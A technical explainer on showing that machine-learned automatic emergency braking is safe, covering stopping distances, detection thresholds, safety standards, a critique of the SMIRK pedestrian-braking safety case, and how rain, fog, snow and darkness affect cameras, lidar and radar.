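# Demonstrating the safety of automatic braking that relies on a learned model: weather, darkness, debris and edge cases

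## How automatic braking works and what must be shown

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) automatically applies a vehicle's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. It normally comes with two simpler aids. Forward collision warning alerts the driver but does not brake, and brake support adds force when the driver presses the pedal too gently. Pedestrian AEB extends the original systems, which braked for the car ahead, to people on foot.

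The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has issued a rule requiring new light vehicles to brake automatically for both vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* reports that 72 percent of fatal rear-end crashes happened in clear weather and about half in daylight. But 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, so a pedestrian system that works well only in daylight would not help in most of them.

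Automatic braking systems increasingly use a learned model, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, to judge whether something ahead is worth stopping for. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that representative data now take the place of a detailed software specification. Engineers therefore have no written rules to check the model against, and must show by other means that it works in rain, fog, snow and darkness, with debris on the road, and in situations that almost never occur.

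### From sensor to brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents every step in the braking chain of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. The chain applies to cases such as a person standing in the lane of a car travelling at 70 km/h on a country road. Production systems differ in their sensors and the order of the steps, but the steps are much the same.

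Automatic braking starts with the sensors. A camera produces a grid of pixel values many times a second. A radar sends out radio waves and measures how far away a reflecting object is and how fast the gap is closing. A lidar does something similar with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Ordinary code then cleans the signal. For a camera, the code evens out light levels, removes noise and shrinks the image, because a single high-definition frame holds over six million values.

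Developers usually use a learned model for the detection step. The model draws a box around each object it finds in the image and assigns it a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. It may fail to draw a box around an object, or it may draw the box correctly but assign the wrong class.

Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the system treats repeated detections of a person as the same person. It also estimates where that person is heading. Developers often write this step as conventional code, but they can also use learned models. Paterson and colleagues note that the system can store only a limited number of tracked objects, so the software must merge some and discard others. The system can therefore lose an object even after the detector has found it.

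The next step is to calculate the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. This gives the seconds left if neither party changes course or speed. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a person standing 78 m ahead is four seconds away. The calculation is a line of ordinary code. In SMIRK, the radar finds an object, the code calculates the time to collision, and the camera image goes to the learned detector only if the result is below four seconds. The detector then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. An object that the radar never reports will therefore never reach the learned model, however good the model is.

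Ordinary code handles most of the decision to brake and the braking itself. SMIRK's code compares the model's confidence with a threshold and rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. It also uses a second learned model to check whether the image resembles the training data. If all the checks pass, a brake manager sends the braking command and pressure builds in the brakes. A proposal to amend the UN's AEB regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would clarify that emergency braking means a demand for at least 5.0 m/s² of deceleration.

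Whether all this happens soon enough depends on the stopping distance:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the car's speed when the object first becomes detectable, and *t* is the delay between that moment and full braking. The delay includes image capture, computation, any extra frames the tracker waits for, and the build-up of brake pressure. The car loses no speed during the delay, so it travels *v* × *t*. The second term is the distance the car travels while braking at a constant deceleration *a*. It follows from setting the car's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², equal to the work the brakes do over that distance, *mad*; the mass cancels. This term is proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

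At 70 km/h, with an assumed delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car travels 9.7 m before it brakes and 37.8 m while braking, 47.5 m in all. The four-second gate opened at 78 m, so the system has about 30 m to spare, or about a second and a half. A camera that takes ten images a second captures about fifteen in that time. If the detector first reports the person at 30 m, it is too late to avoid the collision, and the car hits them at roughly 48 km/h.

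Bad weather can delay detection, and it reduces the grip that limits the deceleration *a*. If *a* is, for example, 2 m/s² on a slippery surface, the same car needs 104 m to stop, so a gate that opens at 78 m opens too late even with a perfect detector.

### Missed detections and false braking

A braking system can fail to brake for a real obstacle, which is called a missed detection when the model is at fault. It can also brake hard when nothing ahead warrants it, which is called false, phantom or ghost braking. SMIRK's top-level safety requirement, that the system shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, rules out both errors.

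Borg and colleagues rated the two hazards on severity and on controllability, meaning how well the people involved can still avert harm. They rated the missed pedestrian very high on severity but also high on controllability, because the driver can brake. They rated ghost braking high on severity and very low on controllability, because the driver cannot counteract it. The controllability rating for the missed pedestrian looks generous, since AEB is meant to act when the driver has not braked, and a driver who has come to trust the system may be slower to brake. However, a missed detection by a pure assistance system leaves the pedestrian about as safe as if the car had no AEB, while false braking creates a new danger.

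False braking worries both drivers and regulators. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* reports that eleven motorists allege their cars braked without warning, one of them at 100 km/h on a motorway with children aboard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), France's representative told a UN working party that the national market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports, and the carmakers' association replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress an unwanted intervention. The rate of false braking can't be calculated from these counts because they don't include the distance the cars drove.

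Frequent false braking can also lead to missed detections, because drivers may switch the system off, and it then detects nothing. The UN regulation on AEB, as reproduced by MarkLines, acknowledges that a system cannot reach the required performance in all conditions, and states that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off.

Adjusting the confidence threshold is the easiest change for a developer to make, but it cannot reduce both errors at once. Suppose the code acts on a detection only when the model's score is at or above a threshold θ. The missed-detection rate is then the share of real pedestrians who score below θ, and the false-report rate is the share of pedestrian-free images in which something scores at or above θ. A threshold could eliminate both errors only if every pedestrian scored higher than every non-pedestrian, and in practice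 the scores overlap. For example, a child in dark clothes at 60 m may score lower than a road sign with a vaguely human outline. Raising θ prevents some false reports from such signs but also causes the system to miss some of these children.

In a hypothetical test, a model is shown 1,000 images with a pedestrian and 1,000 without. At θ = 0.5 it misses 30 pedestrians and raises 10 false reports; at θ = 0.8 it misses 120 and raises one. No setting of θ gives both 30 misses and one false report. To achieve that, the developer has to reduce the overlap between the two groups of scores with a better model, better data or another sensor. The overlap also changes with conditions. If darkness lowers the scores of real pedestrians, a threshold tuned in daylight will produce more misses at night, even with the same software.

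Empty road is so common that designers have a strong reason to set a high threshold. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and nearly all of them show nobody in the car's path. One false report per thousand images would come to 36 an hour. The time-to-collision gate removes many of these, and so does tracking if the code waits for the same object in, for example, three successive images. Waiting for two more images delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 4 m. Tracking also removes fewer false reports than it would if errors were independent, in which case three in a row at one in a thousand each would occur once in a billion. Successive images of the same road sign are almost the same picture, so a model that is wrong about the first will probably be wrong about the next two.

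### Dangerous with no part broken

Traditional vehicle safety engineering looks for faults such as a cracked solder joint, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error, but AEB can cause a crash without any of them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a car on a highway whose AEB mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The camera delivered a correct image, the code ran as written, and the brakes responded as commanded. The model was not good enough at telling signs from vehicles in that circumstance, which ISO calls the triggering condition. A triggering condition can also expose a gap in the specification, where nobody had considered that the object might appear on a road.

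Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express this with the requirements engineering formula *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*, which means that, given the assumptions about the world *D*, the system as specified *S* satisfies the requirement *R*. In their braking example, *R* is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians, *S* is a learned detector joined to a conventional brake controller, and *D* includes the assumption that people are visible. If fog changes *D* to some *D′*, *R* can fail even though *S* is unchanged. The problem is harder with a learned model because part of *D* is implicit in the training data. For example, if nearly all the pedestrians in the data were adults, the system depends on an assumption about height that no engineer wrote down.

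### Standards and the safety case

Three ISO documents and one academic method divide up this ground.

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It excludes nominal performance, which is how well a fault-free system does its job. The current edition dates from 2018. A twelve-week ballot on a draft to replace one of its parts, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, is scheduled to start on 14 October 2026.

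ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but still perform inadequately, and its scope explicitly includes emergency intervention systems. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body, dates the start of that work to October 2025. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests whether the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones, for instance through long road trials or simulation, adding each one found to the known list. The developer then estimates how likely the system is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found, and the whole approach depends on that estimate being sound.

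ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. The first edition, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers data sets, testing, safety analysis and monitoring after sale. ISO set no detailed requirements that every product must meet, reasoning that the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology moves too fast, so each project has to build its own safety argument. Since February 2026, ISO has listed this document as due for revision too.

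AMLAS is a method from the University of York, not a standard. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published version 1 in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and the group's 2025 journal article keeps the same six stages. In the first stage, the developer defines what the learned component must contribute to the safety of the whole vehicle. In the second, the developer turns that into requirements the model can be measured against. The third stage is assembling data to match those requirements, and the fourth is training the model. In the fifth, the model is tested on verification data, which its developers kept out of training and use only for this final check. In the sixth, the developer puts the model into the vehicle's system and tests whether the vehicle-level requirements still hold. If any stage fails, the developer may have to return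 to an earlier one.

AMLAS produces a safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. It splits a top claim into narrower ones until each rests on something concrete, such as a test result or a review record, and it states its assumptions alongside the claims. This is valuable largely because it makes the argument easier to challenge. An assessor who thinks there is too little night-time data, for example, can point to the exact claim that depends on it.

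### The claim to demonstrate

The developer needs a top claim that evidence could refute. Neither "the system is safe" nor SMIRK's "if and only if" can serve as that claim, because no learned model is free of error.

The first element of the safety claim is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is claimed to work, including roads, speeds, weather and light. For AEB, the ODD limits the claim but not the conditions the car is driven in, because few drivers stop when fog thickens. A developer who finds failures in fog can improve the system or exclude fog from the ODD. Excluding fog makes the claim easier to defend but doesn't make pedestrians in fog any safer, so the developer also has to state what the system does when conditions fall outside the ODD.

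The second element is the list of objects. "Pedestrians" is too vague unless it is clear whether the term includes children, wheelchair users and people lying on the road. Debris needs a minimum size or mass, below which the vehicle should keep driving.

The rates of missed detection and false braking need different denominators. A missed detection can occur only when there is something to detect, so it is naturally counted per encounter, meaning one whole approach to an object. False braking can happen on any stretch of road, so the developer counts it per kilometre or per hour. ISO uses the term "acceptance criterion" for the level that a developer must reach, and mentions deriving one from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres.

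The claim about missed detections has to hold in each condition cell, meaning each combination of condition values, such as heavy rain, an unlit road and a pedestrian at 40 m. An overall average is not enough, because it can be low even when the system misses many people in rare conditions. Suppose 95 percent of encounters happen in good conditions, where the system misses 0.5 percent, and the remaining 5 percent happen on unlit roads in rain, where it misses 20 percent. The overall miss rate is then only about 1.5 percent.

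The developer must show two things with a stated statistical confidence. First, in every condition cell of the ODD, for every listed class of object and at every speed up to the stated limit, the system fails to detect the object in time to brake as required in at most a fraction *p* of encounters. Second, across all driving in the ODD, the system brakes hard without cause at most *f* times per million kilometres.

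## A published safety case for clear daylight

SMIRK's developers published the complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code and 185 GB of labelled images. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first such case for a driver-assistance system to be both complete and open to outside inspection. Readers can trace a hazard to a test result and check the arithmetic at each step.

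SMIRK's detection rates do not show what cars on sale can do. The detector is a small off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million parameters, trained and tested only on simulated images. The *SMIRK* project page from RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, forbids any use in a real vehicle. It also states that the safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces and assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

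The team deliberately chose an easy operational design domain. The road is a single-lane asphalt country road through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

### From two hazards to a set of limits

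Each of the two hazards, the missed pedestrian and ghost braking, became one requirement on the learned component. It must identify the pedestrian in every valid scenario once the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble its training data. Neither requirement gives a tester a number to check, so the team added numerical limits for objects inside the four-second gate:

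- The model correctly locates the pedestrian in at least 93 percent of images within 80 m.
- It misses the pedestrian in at most 7 percent of images within 50 m.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1 percent of images within 80 m.
- At most 3 percent of windows of five consecutive images contain two or more misses, within 80 m.

The model must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process at least ten images a second. It must meet its requirements whatever the pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance. Size and appearance were added late, as a result of a formal inspection of the requirements document in which reviewers each read the text alone before meeting to compare findings.

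The 93 percent requirement comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then confirmed that its model could meet it. Nobody derived the figure from a tolerable number of collisions. A model that passes has met its specification, but whether 93 percent is strict enough remains an open question.

### Working down from a system target

Aviation has a more systematic way of setting such a number. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect "no entry" signs while the aircraft is taxiing, and warns the crew before they enter a restricted area.

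Aviation guidance sets the tolerable probability of a failure according to its severity. A failed warning counts as minor here because the pilots are still watching for the signs, and the target for a minor failure is one in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it, then divides this target among the components. The learned component may fail with a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, this is halved to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

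The next step is to get from a taxi operation to a single image. The aircraft's top taxiing speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time leave room for twelve images in which to find the sign. The software confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of the twelve, so it takes seven misses to lose one. If the model misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing the sign is

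*P* = Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the twelve images the model misses. *P* reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit a little lower, at 0.1, where *P* is about 5 in 100,000. A strict target for the system has become a fairly relaxed one for the model, which may miss one image in ten.

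This relaxation is valid only if the misses are independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent. Suppose low sun washes out the sign on one approach in ten, and the model misses it in all twelve images. The miss rate per image is still 10 percent, but the system now fails on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai therefore uses the formula only to set requirements. The developer must then verify the finished component on real, correlated sequences, against both the limit per image and the target per taxi operation. The derivation also leaves out false detections, one of the two types of error that matter for a car.

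### Misses that come in runs

SMIRK's limit on five-image windows deals with the same problem. Borg and colleagues don't explain the limit, but one possible reason is that five images, at ten a second, cover half a second of driving.

SMIRK's requirements allow a model to miss at most 7 percent of images within 50 m. If a model misses 7 percent and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses five images in a row, which span half a second, is 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. If one lasting cause, such as rain on the lens, produces all the misses, a five-image window with one miss will usually have five, so the chance is about 7 percent. That is some 40,000 times as high, although the miss rate per image is the same.

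The window limit would reject the second model, because 7 percent of its windows contain two or more misses and the limit is 3 percent. It would also reject the first. With independent misses at 7 percent, about 4.2 percent of windows contain at least two, so the window limit is stricter than the 7 percent limit even when nothing is wrong with the lens. However, it treats a window with two misses the same as a window with five, so a detector that misses the person intermittently can get the same score as one that loses the person completely.

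### Eight people and five shapes

The team generated all of its images by script. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures: six adults in casual, business casual and business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Each figure went through 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it walks along the road, towards or away from the car. The car stands still in every scenario, so the model learned from images taken from a stationary car.

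In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. These shapes represent everything that SMIRK should not brake for.

The team divided the data by figure:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
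| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The team split the images by figure, so to score well the model has to recognise figures that were not in its training data. A random split would have put nearly identical pictures of the same figure in both training and testing, and the model could then have scored well by recognising individuals. Engineers from a different company, who had taken no part in developing the model, led the verification.

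The verification data contain 208,884 images from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios and 40 shape scenarios, or about 110 images per scenario. They show only three people and two shapes, on the same kind of road and in the same sunlight. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of how much the test covers.

### What the verification found

SMIRK's second learned model, an anomaly detector that rejects unfamiliar input, changes the results considerably. Borg and colleagues report them with and without it:

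| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The complete system met all four limits. It also met the other two. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 of the 100 milliseconds available. The independent verifiers concluded that the model satisfied its requirements, but several of the figures need closer examination.

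The complete system had repeated misses in 2.3 percent of windows. That is within the 3 percent limit used in the test reports, but it fails the written requirement that 99 percent of windows be free of repeated misses, which allows only 1 percent. An assessor would have to ask the team which limit it meant, and why.

The same results show that misses come in runs. Within 80 m, the detector alone missed about 0.14 percent of the images that contained a pedestrian. If those misses were independent, about 0.002 percent of windows would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13 percent, about 70 times higher and almost equal to the miss rate, as it would be if the misses came in unbroken runs. The simulated weather was perfect, so rain on the lens could not have caused the runs.

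Borg and colleagues report separate results for pedestrians whose bounding box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector missed 165 of these 1,031 images, or 16 percent. It also missed exactly 165 images within 50 m overall, so these are very probably the same ones. The 7 percent limit applies to all images within 50 m together, and 165 misses are less than 0.2 percent of that total of more than 90,000. SMIRK would have failed if the team had applied the limit separately to people at the edge of the view. Borg and colleagues record the weakness as an expected effect of partly hidden pedestrians, but the system has the least time to brake when a person enters the view close to the car.

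The anomaly detector brought false positives below the limit, but it rejected real people too. It added 2,762 misses across the verification data, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. He was the only adult man in the verification data, and the three figures in the development data all wore ordinary clothes. Splitting the data by figure exposed a problem that a random split would probably have hidden.

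The false-positive rate per image is only loosely related to how often the car would brake unnecessarily. The team counted a box as a false positive if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, was below 0.5. A badly placed box around a real child therefore counts as an error, although braking for that child would be correct. About half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 m were of this kind, and the rest were pyramids. After the anomaly detector rejected every shape, 23 false positives remained, mostly distant children.

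The confidence threshold also transferred poorly to new data. The team set it at 0.448 on development images, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The same threshold gave a rate of 0.42 percent on the internal test data and 0.21 percent on the verification data. The three sets had the same road, light and camera, and differed only in the people and shapes.

### Twenty-five scenarios and two collisions

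Tests on recorded images cannot show whether the car stops, so the team ran the complete system in the simulator, in scenarios where the car would hit the pedestrian unless SMIRK braked. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction. Each of these six variables had three to six values, giving 2,430 combinations.

The team used pairwise selection to reduce these to 25. The aim is a small set of tests in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. For example, at least one test should have a child and a fast car, at least one a child at long distance, and at least one a fast car at long distance. The reasoning is that most failures need only one or two conditions. The tests can still miss a failure that occurs only with a child, a fast car and a long distance together, because no test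 has to combine all three.

The published list of scenarios covers only 21 of the 30 possible pairs of six appearances and five directions, although Borg and colleagues describe the coverage of pairs as complete. Each scenario can cover only one pair, so the 25 scenarios could not cover them all. All nine missing pairs involve someone walking straight towards or straight away from the car, including a child walking towards it. The speeds are also mostly low. The car starts at less than 25 km/h in 13 scenarios and at 54 km/h or more in only five, although the claimed domain extends to 70 km/h.

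The team applied the same method to shapes, reducing 324 combinations to 13 scenarios. It then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent in every numerical value.

SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. In each pedestrian scenario, it braked on the first image after the radar's estimate of the time to collision fell below four seconds, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them.

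In the first collision, a woman starts 20 m ahead of a car and runs towards it at 3 m/s while it travels at 16 m/s (58 km/h). At an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car takes two seconds and 16 m to stop. She covers 6 m in that time, so avoiding the collision would take 22 m, 2 m more than the starting gap. The collision was nearly unavoidable, but its severity is harder to explain. The car had barely slowed when it hit her, at a recorded 15.99 m/s, though braking at even 5 m/s² should have cut its speed by about 6 m/s. The radar may have begun tracking her late. The delay in the test records is measured from the radar's first report below four seconds, so it would not show whether that report was late.

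The second collision involves a woman who starts 15 m ahead and walks diagonally towards a car travelling at 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 12.1 m to stop, and she comes about 1.5 m closer while it does. That leaves little more than a metre, which the car covers in about an eighth of a second, so any longer delay in braking causes a collision. With SMIRK, the car hit her at 3.11 m/s, after losing 92 percent of its kinetic energy.

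Both scenarios count as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake. That is a reasonable test of the learned model, which has no control over how close a person is when they appear, but it doesn't test whether the pedestrian survives. The four-second gate gives enough room only when the sensors can detect the person four seconds before a collision, and these two scenarios began with little more than one second left. A claim about avoiding collisions therefore has to state how early the pedestrian becomes visible.

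### What the case leaves out

The safety case does not cover night, rain, snow, fog or dirty sensors. It also excludes other traffic, more than one pedestrian, and anyone sitting or lying on the road. Besides people, the only objects it covers are the five simple shapes, so it contains no evidence about animals, fallen cargo or road signs.

Borg and colleagues warn about negative examples, the images that teach a model what is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road collects these incidentally, since it records bins, shadows and signposts. In the simulator, objects appear only if a script adds them, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. Only about 2 percent of the development images contained no pedestrian, and most of those showed empty road. The few that showed a cylinder proved essential for teaching the model to tell people from shapes. Borg and colleagues consider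 how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

The evidence on false braking is the weaker half of the case, because the false-positive rate of 0.015 percent comes from an almost empty road and cannot be assumed to hold on a street. The radar evidence is similarly limited. Borg and colleagues gave every shape the same simple spherical radar signature, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

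### What rain or night would undo

SMIRK's safety case contains all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. The table gives an estimate of what would happen to each item if the team added rain or night to the claim.

| Evidence | Items | If rain or night is added |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level safety requirement | 1 | Stands |
| Templates for the arguments | 6 | Stand |
| Description of the operating conditions | 1 | Rewrite |
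| Descriptions of the system and the learned component; hazard ratings | 3 | Check and probably revise |
| Requirements on the model, and their inspection | 2 | Revise and inspect again |
| Requirements on the data, and their inspection | 2 | Revise and inspect again |
| Three data sets, the record of how they were made, and the data checks | 5 | Extend and repeat |
| The trained model and its development record | 2 | Retrain |
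| Internal test results, verification record and verification results | 3 | Repeat |
| Driving scenarios, system test results and list of known errors | 3 | Extend and repeat |
| The six completed arguments | 6 | Rewrite |

Only seven of the 34 items would certainly survive, and six of those are templates.

Some of the changes are easy to overlook. The controllability rating for a missed pedestrian depends on the driver, who also sees the pedestrian later in the dark. The team checked the four-second gate against braking distances, which are longer on a wet road. The team's automated data checks compare the colours of new images with those of existing ones, so they would flag night images as errors until someone replaced the reference.

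Adding three levels of light and three of rain would also turn 2,430 combinations of scenarios into 21,870. Pairwise selection could still reduce these to a few dozen that include each pedestrian in heavy rain and each pedestrian in the dark, but they might not include a given pedestrian in heavy rain in the dark.

Retraining would also invalidate the daylight results. A model trained on additional rain and night images has different parameters and may perform worse in sunshine, so the team would have to run every daylight test again. It could only partly reuse its daylight images. If the developers adjust the system because it rejected the construction worker, his images no longer provide an independent check on the result. A new check would need a figure the developers have not used, and the team has already used all eight.

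## What rain, fog, snow and darkness do to detection

SMIRK's safety case applies only in sunshine. To extend such a case to rain, fog, snow or darkness, a developer has to know how each condition changes each sensor's signal and how many more objects the learned model misses as a result.

### Rain, and water on the sensor

Raindrops scatter light and add streaks and a faint haze to a camera image, which lowers the contrast of distant objects. A lidar pulse can bounce off a nearby drop before it reaches the road, and puddles deflect pulses away from the sensor.

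*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman et al., 2023) tested a camera, a lidar and a radar in an indoor hall with controlled rain and fog, as a car drove towards them from 20 m away. The number of lidar points from the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry conditions to about 8,000 in rain. The radar detected the car in every condition, with the fewest points in heavy rain. It also detected the raindrops themselves, out to about 5 m in light rain (16 mm/h) and 11 m in heavy rain (98 mm/h). These detections could mask a weak reflector close to the radar.

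Rain in the air takes little energy from a radar signal over braking distances. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) gives a formula for the power received, in decibels, from an object at distance *r*. Distance contributes −40 log₁₀ *r*, so doubling it cuts the received power to a sixteenth. Rain contributes −8.686 γ*r*, where γ grows with the rain rate. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts the loss for a 77 GHz car radar at about 10 dB per kilometre in rain of 25 mm/h. A signal travels 160 m to reach a person 80 m away and return, so it loses 1.6 dB, or about 31 percent of its power, to the rain. A radar that could detect this person up to 88 m away in dry air could still detect them at 80 m in this rain.

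The same survey gives lidar a loss of about 35 dB per kilometre when visibility is below 500 m, which would remove 72 percent of the light over the same path. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) models rain over 200 m and instead finds that radar loses more than lidar, though neither loses much. These results may not conflict, because the survey bases its lidar figure on visibility, not rain rate.

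Water on the sensor is probably the bigger problem. A drop on a lens bends light and blurs one patch of the image. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) describes a very small test with a camera mounted outside the car and an old, lightweight detector, YOLOv4-tiny. The detector found the pedestrian in 100 percent of images in dry weather, 8.3 percent in rain, and 41.6 percent in rain with an air jet blowing across the lens. These rates don't apply to a camera behind a windscreen, where the wipers clear the view. But any drop that stays in place keeps blurring the same patch, so it causes misses in consecutive images.

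Weather can affect radar too. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), a film of water on the sensor can distort the beam, while a cover of ice has no effect. Spray from other vehicles may cause false detections, although one test found the droplets too small to reflect the signal.

### Fog and snow

Fog droplets are tiny, and there are so many of them that they scatter light out of every line of sight and fill the gap with grey. The usual description is the Koschmieder model, in which the contrast of an object falls exponentially with its distance *d*:

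*C*(*d*) = *C*₀ × e^(−β*d*)

Here *C*₀ is the contrast close up and β measures the density of the fog. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 m, a person keeps 30 percent of their contrast at 40 m and 9 percent at 80 m. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so if the fog scatters it about as strongly as visible light, the echo from 40 m is also down to 9 percent of its strength in clear air. A 77 GHz radar signal has a wavelength of about 4 mm, far larger than a fog droplet, so it passes through almost unaffected.

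Sezgin and colleagues tested extremely dense fog, with a visibility of about 8 m. The number of lidar points from the ground dropped to about 2,000, and the fog produced a ring of false returns around the sensor. The camera detector's confidence in detecting the car matched its level in dry air only at close range. The radar lost only a few points.

Falling snow hides parts of the scene from the camera and lidar. It also weakens the radar signal. The 2021 survey estimates a loss of about 6 dB per kilometre in snowfall of 10 mm/h, with wet snow causing more loss than dry snow. Snow that builds up on a sensor can block it completely. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) shows a lidar that has lost its forward view this way.

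### Darkness and glare

In the dark, a camera collects less light, so random noise makes up more of each pixel value. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but this blurs anything that moves. Sezgin and colleagues found that their night images were the blurriest and suspect that longer exposure was the cause. Their detector often failed to find the car in the dark, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The test was severe because only the car's own lights were on and nothing lit it from the front.

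When glare from a low sun or an oncoming headlamp exceeds the brightest value a pixel can record, that part of the image becomes uniformly white and contains no detail for the model to use. The camera may also shorten its exposure to compensate, which darkens the rest of the image. A pedestrian who walks in front of oncoming headlights can therefore disappear for a second or two.

Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so darkness has little effect on them. This makes them useful alongside a camera at night, provided they can do the camera's job. According to the 2021 survey, radar's low spatial resolution makes it poor at detecting pedestrians and judging an object's shape. In a design like SMIRK's, where the radar detects a possible object and the camera must confirm it, using two sensors adds no redundancy against missed detections, because a failure of either one is enough to prevent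 braking.

### Failures that strike several sensors at once

A safety case may argue that two different sensors are unlikely to miss the same object. This argument is strong for random hardware faults but weaker for weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor problems by cause and treats weather as a triggering condition, as defined in ISO 21448, because no part is broken. Its list shows that one cause often affects several sensors. Fog lowers contrast for the camera and scatters the lidar's pulses. Dirt, mud or ice can cover the lidar's window, and deposits on the radar's plastic cover (the radome) weaken its signal. All of these problems could plausibly occur on a single journey along a dirty winter road.

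Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2 percent of pedestrians in clear air and 40 percent in fog, and 5 percent of encounters happen in fog. Each sensor then misses 3.9 percent overall. Both miss the same pedestrian in 0.84 percent of encounters, more than five times the 0.15 percent obtained by multiplying the two averages, because in fog they both miss the pedestrian in 16 percent of encounters. Even the higher figure assumes that their errors are independent within the fog, which is optimistic because a distant person in dark clothes is hard for both to detect.

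Paek and Kong measured how sensor combinations perform in real weather, using K-Radar, a Korean data set with camera, lidar and radar recordings. They trained one network to work with any combination of the three. The scores below are average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) plotted against recall (the share of real objects found) as the confidence threshold varies.

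| Sensors in use | Normal weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.9 | no usable result |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Radar | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 65.4 |
| All three | 78.8 | 65.8 |

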